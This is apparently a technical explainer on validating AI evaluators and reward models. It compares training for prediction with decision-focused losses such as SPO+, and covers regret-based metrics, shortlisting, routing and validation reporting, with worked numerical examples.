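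The best reward for code also depends on the language model that learns from it. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares several automatic rewards on four models. Rewards based on running the code gave the highest peak performance for Qwen2.5-Coder, but those based on checking it without running it worked better for the other three. A reward for correct syntax left the performance of models that write from left to right fairly stable, but it reduced the success rate of DiffuCoder, which generates code differently, from 65.2% to 49.4% on one benchmark.

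## Should an evaluator be trained to predict values or to make good choices?

Teams usually train an evaluator to predict, for example by minimising the squared difference between its scores and the real outcomes. If the scores are used only to choose among options, a team could instead use decision-focused training, which minimises the regret of the choices the evaluator leads to. This helps most when the evaluator is too simple to fit the outcomes well.

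### A loss that measures the choice

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study problems in which a model predicts costs and a solver then finds the plan with the lowest predicted total, such as the quickest route through a city. Write c for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted ones, and w(ĉ) for the plan that would be cheapest if the predictions were right. Their SPO loss is the extra true cost of acting on the prediction:

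SPO loss = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

The dot means multiplying each cost by how much of it the plan uses and adding the results. This is regret measured in costs. Choosing one agent from a pool is a special case, where each plan uses a single agent and an agent's cost is the negative of its value.

Suppose road A really takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40. The table compares four predictions. Its last column gives SPO+, a substitute loss explained below.

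| Predicted times for A and B | Squared error | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 60 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 34 and 35 | 41 | 0 | 8 |
| 36 and 35 | 61 | 10 | 12 |
| 40 and 30 | 200 | 10 | 30 |

The first prediction has by far the largest squared error but no SPO loss, because its error is the same for both roads. The SPO loss jumps from 0 to 10 between the second and third predictions because the choice changes. It stays at 10 for the fourth, although that prediction is much worse.

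These jumps and flat stretches make the SPO loss hard to train on. Most training methods change a model's parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss, but a slight change usually has no effect on the SPO loss. When a model's predictions leave several plans tied, Elmachtoub and Grigas score it on the worst of them, since otherwise a model could get a perfect loss by predicting a cost of zero for everything.

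Their substitute, the SPO+ loss, is never lower than the SPO loss and has no jumps:

SPO+ loss = max over all plans w of [(c − 2ĉ) · w] + 2ĉ · w(c) − c · w(c)

With two roads, this becomes much simpler. If the faster road is really faster by D, and the model predicts that it is faster by u, then:

SPO+ loss = max(0, D − 2u)

Here u is negative if the model ranks the roads in the wrong order. The loss falls steadily as the prediction improves and reaches zero once the predicted lead is at least half the true lead. It is also convex in the predictions, so a linear model can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal.

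Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, for a model that can represent any relationship, minimising the average SPO+ loss gives the true average costs, just as minimising squared error does. The proof assumes that costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and that a single plan is best. Without symmetry, SPO+ can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose A is 10 minutes faster than B on 40% of days and 1 minute slower on the rest, and the data doesn't show which days are which. A is 3.4 minutes faster on average, and a model trained on squared error will predict this. But predicting that B is half a minute faster gives a lower average SPO+ loss, 4.4 instead of about 6.0, so training on SPO+ leads to choosing B, which takes 3.4 minutes longer per trip on average.

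### Finding routes with the wrong kind of model

The case for SPO+ is strongest when the model can't represent the real relationship (misspecification). Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 cases in which the costs of two roads follow curves, but the model can draw only straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares, which minimises squared error, stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong road in many cases. Lines fitted by the SPO loss look nothing like the data, but they cross at the point where the better road changes, so the model always chooses correctly.

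In a larger experiment, models had to find a route across a grid of 25 junctions, from one corner to the opposite one. They predicted the costs of all 40 streets from five features, standing for things like the weather or time of day. The researchers generated the true costs from a polynomial and varied its degree from 1 to 8. A linear model is correct at degree 1 and increasingly wrong at higher degrees. The researchers trained linear models on SPO+, squared error and absolute error, and also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curves. They ran each setting 50 times, with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training examples.

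At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models had similar regret, and least squares did slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally had the lowest regret, and random forests matched it only with 5,000 examples. A second experiment, on choosing investments, showed a similar pattern, but SPO+ had a clear advantage only at a higher degree than in the first.

Part of that advantage comes from outliers, because high-degree polynomials produce a few enormous costs that dominate squared error. With 1,000 examples and a degree of 6 or 8, the model trained on absolute error did better than least squares, but SPO+ did better than both. The experiment may understate the benefit of training for decisions. With 100 or 1,000 examples, the researchers used the SPO loss on separate data to choose how strongly to regularize each linear model, so even the models trained on squared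 error were partly tuned for good choices.

### When a model has to fit too much

A model may also choose badly because it uses its limited capacity on irrelevant details. In an example from Lee and colleagues, action 1 succeeds with probability .80 and action 2 with probability .30. Each outcome also has ten features that don't affect the reward, such as lines in a program's log. Each feature is present with probability .10 after action 1 and .90 after action 2.

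Now suppose the model has only one number per action, which it must use as the probability of success and of every other feature. The best fit to the whole outcome is the average of the eleven probabilities:

Action 1: (.80 + 10 × .10)/11 = .164

Action 2: (.30 + 10 × .90)/11 = .845

The model always picks action 2 and loses .80 − .30 = .50. The same model, when fitted only to the reward, estimates .80 for action 1 and .30 for action 2, so it picks action 1. One irrelevant feature is enough to cause the mistake, because it makes the averages .45 and .60.

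The conflict between predicting values and making good choices disappears if the model can use a separate number for the reward, because it can then fit everything at once. A model with limited capacity must trade accuracy on one feature for accuracy on another, and the training loss determines which errors it makes.

This example is an argument against predicting the whole outcome, but not against predicting values, because the model that chooses correctly does so by predicting both values exactly.

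Lee and colleagues trained their own reward model directly on choices, using 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs, each labelled with the program that scored higher when run. On 12,438 other pairs, the model's accuracy rose from 54.5% before this training to 79.4% after it. Learning from real results helped, but the researchers didn't train a similar model to predict the scores themselves, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on the choice.

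### When estimating first works better

Training on decisions can waste data if the model has the right form. Suppose a shop orders stock every morning and loses $1 for each item left over and $1 for each item it runs short. The best order is the median demand, the level that demand exceeds on half the days. The shop assumes demand follows a normal distribution with a known spread, so the median equals the mean.

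If the shop estimates first and then optimises, it uses the standard estimate of mean demand, which is the average of past demand, and orders that amount. With integrated training, it instead picks the order that would have lost the least money on past days, which is the median of past demand.

If demand really is normal, with a standard deviation of 20 items, both methods approach the best order. But a sample median varies more than a sample average. After 100 days, the expected regret is about 8 cents a day for estimating first and 13 cents for integrated training.

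If demand instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones, the true median is 69. Estimating first leads the shop to order about 100, with a regret of about $4.26 a day, however many days of data it collects. The regret of integrated training approaches zero as the shop collects more data.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves two results for a broad class of problems. If the model is well specified and there is enough data, the regret from estimating first is no more likely to exceed any given level than the regret from integrated training. This is because regret near the best decision is roughly proportional to the squared error in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard estimation method, has the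 smallest such error in large samples. If the model is misspecified, estimating first leaves at least as much regret as integrated training when data is unlimited.

With a well-specified model, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so the advantage of estimating first soon becomes small. Integrated training's advantage under a misspecified model can persist however much data is collected. A team with plenty of data and doubts about its model therefore has more to gain from integrated training.

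These theorems don't directly settle how to train a reward model. They assume that the best decision changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas a choice among separate agents jumps from one to another. The basic version also requires the model to have no more parameters than the decision has dimensions, which rules out large neural networks. For linear problems such as route finding, Elmachtoub and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Hu and co-authors, in which estimating the parameters first can reduce regret much faster than integrated training when the model is well specified.

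A further result gives a guarantee for models trained on squared error. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, cite this bound:

Excess SPO loss ≤ diameter × √(excess squared error)

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest loss any model could achieve, and the diameter is the largest distance between two plans. For choosing one option from a list, the diameter is √2, which gives the same limit as the earlier bound for squared errors. Liu and Grigas prove a guarantee of the same order for SPO+ on problems like finding routes, under conditions similar to those of the original proof. Either loss will therefore lead to good choices if the model is flexible enough to bring its excess error close to zero.

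### What a decision loss throws away

A model trained only to make good decisions may be of little use for anything else. Multiplying all its predicted costs by ten doesn't change the SPO loss, so training doesn't ensure that the predictions are in minutes or dollars. A team that also wants to forecast an agent's success rate, or check it against a fixed standard, needs a model that predicts values.

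Accurate value estimates also remain useful when the options or their costs change. In the road example, predictions of 34 minutes for A and 35 for B led to the right choice. If A gets a toll worth 5 minutes, its true total rises to 35, still below B's 40. But the predicted totals become 39 and 35, so the driver takes B and loses the equivalent of 5 minutes. With accurate travel times, the driver could have added the toll and still chosen correctly, without retraining the model.

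A new option can cause the same problem. The predictions of 50 and 60 minutes are harmless while A and B are the only roads. If a third road opens and another model correctly predicts 38 minutes for it, the driver will take it and lose 8 minutes, because the new prediction doesn't share the error in the other two. A team that adds agents to its pool could face this problem if it scores the new ones differently.

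Standard SPO training also assumes that inputs are accurate when the model is used. In *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) point out that weather data may come from the wrong place and patients may misreport their habits. They propose a version that prepares for the worst input errors within a set limit, and it improved decisions in their simulations. They compared it only with other decision-trained models, so the results don't show that models trained to predict values handle bad inputs better.

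### Treatment effects and treatment choices

Researchers who study cause and effect have a similar debate. A firm deciding which customers should get an offer could estimate the treatment effect, which is how much the offer would change each customer's behaviour. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that the firm only needs to know which effects are large enough to justify the offer.

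Suppose an offer is worthwhile if it raises a customer's chance of making a purchase by at least 1 percentage point, and its true effect on one customer is 2 points. An estimate of 8 points is off by 6 but leads to the right decision, while an estimate of 0.5 points is off by only 1.5 but leads to the wrong one.

By the same argument, biased data can be good enough for a decision. If a firm has mostly sent offers to people who were likely to buy anyway, its records will exaggerate the offer's effect. Suppose estimates from these plentiful records average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 1, while unbiased estimates from a small experiment average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The biased estimates have about twice the typical error but almost always lead to the right decision, while the unbiased estimates lead to the wrong one 31% of the time. The bias would do harm if it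 also pushed the estimate above 1 point for a customer on whom the offer has no effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore expect such bias to help mainly when it is stronger for people with larger true effects.

Researchers tested a related idea on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had randomly shown an ad to 85% of nearly 14 million users. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect on each user. Another, trained only on users who hadn't seen the ad, predicted whether each user would become a customer without seeing it. When the researchers used each tree to choose who should see the ad, the second did at least as well no matter how many users were chosen, although the first had more than six times as much training data. The same features predicted both purchases and the ad's effect, but purchases were easier to predict.

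This result comes from only one dataset and one type of model, and both trees learned to predict rather than to minimise regret. The firm also can't use the second tree's scores to decide when to stop, because they don't measure the size of the ad's effect. Such models have sometimes done badly in campaigns to keep customers from leaving, where contacting people can have a negative effect.

A firm can also train a model to choose treatments directly, as a classification problem. The correct label for each person is the better treatment, and each mistake is weighted by how much worse the chosen treatment is. Minimising these weighted mistakes minimises regret. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite work on choosing music playlists in which training on the choice gave better results even with more than half a billion observations. But they recommend continuing to measure effects in experiments, because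 a firm needs these measurements to judge whether its decisions worked.

### Training on rankings

Training on rankings is a compromise between predicting values and minimising regret. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* uses a loss that compares two policies at a time. If policy i is better than policy j:

Loss = ln(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Reward models for text also usually learn from a loss of this form. The loss is smooth, so it is easier to train on than the SPO loss, and errors shared by both scores don't affect it. But it gives a true gap of .01 the same weight as one of .60, and it counts mistakes among the worst policies as heavily as mistakes among the best. Labels that show only which option won can even favour the option with the lower average value. A model trained on such labels would prefer the erratic program in the earlier example to the steady one, and lose about .29 on average.

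The ranking method assumes that a team already knows how some of its policies compare. It represents each policy by the actions it would take in a sample of recorded situations, and a neural network turns these actions into a score. For each of three simulated robots, the researchers saved 50 versions of a policy during training and measured their true performance. They used 30 to train the scoring model, 10 to tune it and 10 to test it. They also tested it on policies from three other algorithms. With four sets of records per robot, there were 12 tasks. The table shows how often the method did best in a comparison with four off-policy estimators:

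| Policies to be ranked | Best rank correlation | Best regret@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions from the same training process | 10 of 12 tasks | 12 of 12 tasks |
| Policies from three other algorithms | 5 of 12 tasks | 6 of 12 tasks |

Regret@3 was always zero for versions from the same training process. The method did worse on policies from other algorithms, whose actions differed much more from those in its training data.

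The four estimators didn't have the known rankings, so the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the ranking loss. A fairer test would train the same network on the policies' true values. The paper mentions this test but doesn't run it.

### When to use each method

Training an evaluator to predict values is the better default when several teams will use it or when it will score agents nobody has built yet. If the model is flexible enough and has enough data, this works well, and the same scores can support forecasts, safety standards and new choices.

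Training on decisions makes more sense when the same kind of choice recurs and the model has to be simple, for example because people need to understand it. It also needs suitable data, since the SPO loss requires the true cost of every option in each training case. A hospital's records lack these costs because they show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, but a team that tests all its agents on the same tasks has them.

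A team can also combine the two approaches. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest a weighted average of the SPO loss and squared error to keep the predictions realistic. A simpler method is to train several models on values and keep the one with the lowest regret on separate tasks. For large reward models, where the theory gives little guidance, a team could include models trained on decisions or rankings in the same comparison.

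## Which metrics should be reported for which use?

One validation can support several decisions, but each decision needs its own metric. The table lists five common uses of an evaluator and what a team should report for each.

| Use | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent against a fixed standard | Each agent's estimated value with a cautious confidence limit, and how often the evaluator approves agents just below the standard | The standard is an absolute level, so errors shared by all agents still cause mistakes |
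| Deploying one agent for all tasks | Regret, plus every agent's true average and average score | Regret measures the loss from this choice, and the averages let readers work it out for a different pool |
| Making a shortlist for real trials | Regret@k for every k the team could afford, plus the lowest true value on the shortlist | Bad agents on the list can do harm while the team tests them |
| Routing each task to an agent | Regret per task, next to the regret of using the best single agent throughout | Accurate averages can hide wrong choices on individual tasks |
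| Training a new agent | The true performance of agents trained with the evaluator | Training produces agents that the validation didn't include |

### Approving an agent against a fixed standard

When a team decides whether an agent meets a standard, a mistake matters more the further the agent's true value is from that standard. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) therefore defines the regret of a wrong decision as this distance, and the regret of a right one as zero. An estimate on the wrong side of the standard is off by at least this distance, so the regret can't exceed the estimation error. This means that accurate value estimates keep regret low for this kind of decision.

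A model with low regret in choosing between agents can still approve agents that fall below a standard. Model N always picks the best agent, but its scores are all .15 too high, so it approves every agent whose true value is up to .15 below the standard. If the standard is a success rate of .50, four of the ten agents meet it, but N approves seven. Model M makes no mistakes at .50 but two at .70, so a good result at one standard does not guarantee a good result at another.

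N never rejects an agent that meets the standard, so all its mistakes are wrong approvals. Wrongly rejecting an agent wastes work, but wrongly approving one may hurt people, so a team should report overestimates and underestimates separately. Once the team has measured N's constant excess in a few real trials, it can easily correct N by subtracting that excess. Subtracting a constant wouldn't help M, because its average signed error is already zero.

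Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit when the judge makes mistakes. People label a small sample of the model's answers. Their labels show how often the judge flags bad answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). The judge then labels a much larger sample. If the limit on the true failure rate is α, a model exactly at the limit would have this share of its answers flagged:

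Expected share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The model passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than expected for a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and people label 100 answers, of which 25 are failures. From these labels, the judge's true positive rate is estimated at .90 and its false positive rate at .10. The judge then labels 10,000 more answers. For a model at the limit, the expected share of flagged answers is .10 + .80 × .25 = .30. To keep the chance of approving such a model to about 5%, the method lowers the cut-off for the flagged share to .25. That cut-off corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%, so a model that fails 22% of the time will usually be rejected even though it meets the limit.

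Most of this safety margin comes from the small human sample. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would correspond to a failure rate of 24.1%. With the 100 human labels and no judge, it would be about 17.9%, so the 10,000 judged answers raise it by less than one percentage point here. The human-labelled answers should also come from the model under test, because a judge's error rates can differ between agents.

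### Deploying one agent or testing a shortlist

For deployment, the correlation between agents' averages is more informative than a correlation pooled over tasks. Viola compared the two on the 702 validations of translation metrics. Given the table of human scores, the correlation between the systems' averages guaranteed a deployment regret of at most five points in 115 validations, while the pooled correlation did so in only 31.

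A team that already uses an agent also needs to know whether the chosen agent is better than its current one. The chosen agent's score is not a sound basis for this comparison, because the highest score is usually too high and its confidence interval is misleading. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% interval doesn't have 95% coverage for an agent picked because it scored highest. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good agents, the interval contains the true value only 78% of the time, and for the highest-scoring of a hundred, 8%. Berman and colleagues warn that correcting the bias usually makes the estimate noisier, sometimes so noisy that a firm can no longer tell whether the new version beats the old one. Testing both agents on fresh tasks avoids the need for this correction.

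For a shortlist of policies, the software package *SCOPE-RL* (2023) reports regret@k along with the worst and average true values of the listed policies and the probability that a tested policy breaks a safety requirement. These added figures would distinguish the two estimators that Kiyohara and colleagues built to score the same on the older measures.

The number of agents a team can test also affects which method looks best. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) compared training algorithms on a simulated one-legged robot. When one randomly chosen policy was tested, behaviour cloning averaged 1,794 points and a more complex algorithm, CQL, averaged 1,773. When every policy was tested, CQL's best reached 2,832 and behaviour cloning's reached 2,179, partly because CQL had 30 versions and behaviour cloning had three. When only a few policies could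 be tested, choosing them at random could also compete with methods designed for selection. A shortlist's regret@k should therefore be reported alongside that of a random shortlist of the same size.

A good shortlist can save many real trials. Viola gives a number of trials per agent that is always enough to find an agent within ε of the best on the list, with a chance of failure of at most δ:

Trials per agent = ln((k − 1)/δ)/ε²

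With ε and δ both at .05, testing all ten agents in the earlier example takes 2,078 trials per agent, or 20,780 in total. Testing only M's top two, which include the best agent, takes 1,199 trials per agent, or 2,398 in total. On seven of eight robot validations, screening with the evaluator would save 21% to 100% of the trials, and on the eighth it would save none. These savings assume that the success rates in the validation are exact.

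### Routing each task

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measures how much a judge helps in choosing between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring answer was selected. Recovery is again the share of the possible gain that was achieved, here relative to a random choice. The dataset's reference scores stand in for the answers' true quality. The judge's scores had a correlation of .47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21%, so following the judge left 79% of the regret of choosing at random.

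Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was .27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the answers separately. A team therefore has to measure recovery in the setting where it will use the judge.

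### Training a new agent

The only direct measure of how useful an evaluator or simulator is for training an agent is the result of that training. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures that are easier to obtain could predict that result. They studied human-behaviour models, which are simulated people that a robot practises with. Researchers usually judge these models by how closely their behaviour resembles recordings of real people.

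The study used eight models of drivers and six of a person handing over an object. The researchers trained a robot policy with each model, repeating the training three times. They tested every policy against a full set of models fitted to separate recordings and averaged the rewards. For each measure of similarity, they picked the model with the highest score and calculated its regret, which is 0 for the best model for training and 1 for the worst.

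Some of the measures compare simple features such as speed. Others first compress each movement into a few numbers, called principal components. The table shows the regret for five of the measures, with a range where the number of components varied.

| Measure of similarity to real people | Driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in simple features | .00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage: how much of the human range the model reproduces | .00 to .20 | 1.00 |
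| Fréchet distance between real and simulated movements | .85 | 1.00 |
| Difference in how varied the movements are | .39 | .07 |
| Density: how closely simulated movements cluster around real ones | .01, but .85 in one setting | .07 |

Choosing by the average difference in simple features gave the best model for driving and the worst for the handover. Density looks the most useful of these measures, but it failed in one driving setting and did badly in most driving tests when a neural network compressed the movements instead. Picking density for its low regret also means choosing the winner among many noisy results, so the optimizer's curse applies.

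The driving results showed most clearly that a more realistic model isn't always more useful. Three driver models learned from data crashed unrealistically often, in 45% to 63% of runs, but some of them trained better policies than the realistic models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult traffic made the policies more robust. Difficulty alone wasn't enough, since drivers that moved at random crashed even more and trained poor policies.

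The study has two weaknesses as a guide to practice. Its "true" rewards come from simulated people, so the ranking might change with real ones. It also compares each measure with a "random" baseline that is the average regret of all the measures. If most measures lead to bad choices, one of them can beat this baseline and still do worse than picking a model at random. A proper baseline would average the regret of all eight or all six models.

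### Where regret falls short

A team needs the true value of every candidate to calculate regret, since the best candidate may be one it didn't test. Noise in the real trials also inflates measured regret, just as it inflates a winning score. With ten equally good agents and 100 trials each, measured regret can average about .06 even though the true regret is zero.

To check the regret estimate, the team can split the real trials in two, find the best agent on one half, and measure its lead over the chosen agent on the other half. On average, this split estimate is no higher than the true regret, because the agent that scores highest on the first half may not actually be the best. The ordinary estimate is on average no lower than the true regret, so the two estimates give a rough range.

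A single choice is also weak evidence of an evaluator's expected regret. In the earlier case of two agents with a gap of .05 and noise of .10 in the scores, the expected regret is .018, but any one choice has a regret of either 0 (64% of the time) or .05. Estimating the expected regret with a standard error of .005 takes about 23 independent choices.

Zero regret can also be luck, since a random pick from three agents is the best one a third of the time. It also means little when the agents' ranking is the same in every test. Prado and colleagues note this limitation in their debt-collection simulations.

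The pool also affects the result. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the judge's correlation rose from .47 to .82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at telling the other answers apart. A team that will choose among similar agents should therefore test its evaluator on similar agents.

### When the pool changes

Someone who reads a validation may have only some of the agents it tested. Viola offers a measure for this situation, the worst rank violation. For each task, it uses the largest gap in true value between two agents where the better one doesn't get the higher score, or zero if there is no such pair. It then averages these gaps over tasks.

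This number is the largest routing regret that any choice of pools can cause. Suppose the evaluator picks agent a from a pool in which agent b is the best. Then b's score is no higher than a's, so the two form one of the pairs above. The regret is therefore at most the largest gap, and it equals that gap when the pool contains only the two agents with the largest gap. For deployment, the same calculation uses the agents' averages instead of their results on each task.

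Regret can depend heavily on the pool of available policies. With matched scenes and all six policies available, routing by scores from the robot simulator SIMPLER loses 1.7 points per task, compared with 14.2 for the worst pair of policies on each task. Of the eleven validations with full tables, eight had more routing regret with the worst pools than with the full pool, and four had more deployment regret.

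The measure also detects lucky choices. One of the invented evaluators had zero regret because it scored agent 1 correctly, but it ranked the other nine in reverse order. Its worst rank violation is .40 because, without agent 1, it would pick agent 10, with a success rate of .20, over agent 2, with .60.

The worst rank violation covers only agents that were in the validation. Viola proves that a 95% guarantee for a new agent can't always be informative unless the validation includes at least 19 agents, and the robot studies compare at most eight. The 19-agent minimum is again for a worst case, in which the new agent always fails but gets the highest score. In the translation data, correlation-based guarantees calculated without one system still held about 99% of the time when that system was added.

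### What a validation should publish

Viola turns these points into a "validation card", a list of what the people who validate an evaluator should publish:

- The full tables of true outcomes and scores, with the number of trials behind each outcome and the regret of each kind of choice.
- If the full tables aren't available, the MMRV with the number of agents, and whether one agent had the single highest score on every task. Readers also need each agent's true average and average score, and the worst rank violation for routing and for deployment.
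- The decision that the validation is meant to support, and the agents and tasks it covers.

A correlation may appear on the card only alongside other figures, and it should be labeled as pooled or calculated within tasks. Of the 52 robot validations that Viola collected, 48 already report the MMRV. None of the sources fully states the decision.

The full tables are the most useful item because readers can use them to calculate regret for their own pool and check whether the scores are too high or too low. The two sets of averages are enough for deployment. Viola designed the card for routing, deployment and shortlists, so a team that uses an evaluator for training still has to report how the trained agents performed.

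### How many trials and tasks are enough

The number of trials limits what any evaluator can guarantee. Viola examined four real robot experiments with reported trial counts, which ranged from 10 to 75 for each policy on each task. If every true success rate can lie anywhere in its 95% interval, the smallest routing regret that even a perfect evaluator could guarantee is between 8 and 22 points, depending on the experiment, so none of the four allows a guarantee of at most five points.

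The likely loss is much smaller. If the published rates are exactly right and someone repeats the experiments, choosing the policy that does best on each task has a 91% to 99.7% chance of losing at most five points. These trial counts can therefore support a reasonable choice but not a strict guarantee.

A strict guarantee takes far more trials. AutoEval's automatic scorer made no routing mistakes in its published results, which used 50 trials for each policy on each task. But after allowing for chance in both the scores and the real outcomes, Viola can guarantee only that the scorer's regret is at most 30 points. Guaranteeing at most five points at the same success rates would take about 1,000 trials for each policy on each task, or 30,000 supervised trials for six policies and five tasks.

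New tasks add another source of uncertainty. If tasks are random draws from the work ahead, and B is the average routing regret on the tasks in the validation, then the regret on new tasks is at most ε with 95% confidence when the number of tasks T satisfies:

T ≥ 2ε × ln(20)/(ε − B)²

With a regret limit of five points, a validation needs 120 tasks if it shows no regret, 188 if it shows a regret of one point, and 333 if it shows two. The formula assumes that the true outcomes on those tasks are known exactly, so repeated trials are still needed. It also doesn't apply to hand-picked tasks, which most benchmarks use.

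### A procedure for testing an evaluator

A team can combine these measures in six steps:

1. State the decision and the largest loss the team would accept.
2. Fix the pool and the tasks before looking at any scores. Include agents that are close competitors, and draw the tasks at random from the real work where possible.
3. Run every agent on these tasks and record the real outcomes. The outcomes have to be fresh, which means that nobody has used them to train the evaluator or adjust its settings.
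4. Calculate the estimation error and the regret, with an interval for each. For regret, look at the interval for the difference between the chosen agent and each rival. As Berman and colleagues point out, standard resampling methods become unreliable when the top agents are equally good.
5. Vary the pool by removing agents, especially the winner, and calculate the worst rank violation.
6. Compare the chosen agent with a random pick and with the agent now in use. For routing, also compare the results with those of the best single agent.

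### The procedure applied to M and N

Suppose a team wants to deploy one of the ten agents in the earlier example and currently uses agent 3, which succeeds 55% of the time. The team runs every agent on 400 new tasks. For simplicity, we assume the measured success rates equal the true ones. The intervals below treat the agents' results as independent.

M's estimation errors are smaller than N's. Chance alone would make even a perfect evaluator seem to be off by about .02 on average, so it is hard to tell from the trials whether M's small errors are real. M's two errors of .11 are large enough to detect, and it is obvious that N overestimates every agent by .15.

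Judged by regret, N is the better model. M picks agent 2, which gives a regret of .20 (95% interval .14 to .26). N picks agent 1, whose lead over every other agent is well outside the margin of error, so N's regret is almost certainly zero.

Varying the pool shows when M's mistake matters. The table gives the average regret over all possible pools of each size:

| Agents in the pool | Random pick | Model M | Model N |
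|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .107 | .004 | 0 |
| 5 | .243 | .044 | 0 |
| 10 | .360 | .200 | 0 |

M chooses the wrong agent only when the pool contains both agent 1 and agent 2. This is true of one of the 45 possible pairs, so a team that often compares two randomly chosen agents would lose very little by using M. But M's worst rank violation is .20, while N's is zero.

Both models' choices do better than a random pick, but only N's gives the team a clear reason to switch from agent 3. Switching to M's choice raises the success rate by an estimated .05, with an interval of −.02 to .12, so the switch might lower the rate. Switching to N's choice raises it by an estimated .25, with an interval of .19 to .31.

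If agent 1 also has to meet a fixed standard, the team should judge it by its real trials instead of N's score of .95. N chose agent 1 without using these trials, so the choice doesn't bias their results. They give a success rate of .80 with a lower 95% limit of .77, which is enough for a standard of .70 but not for one of .90.
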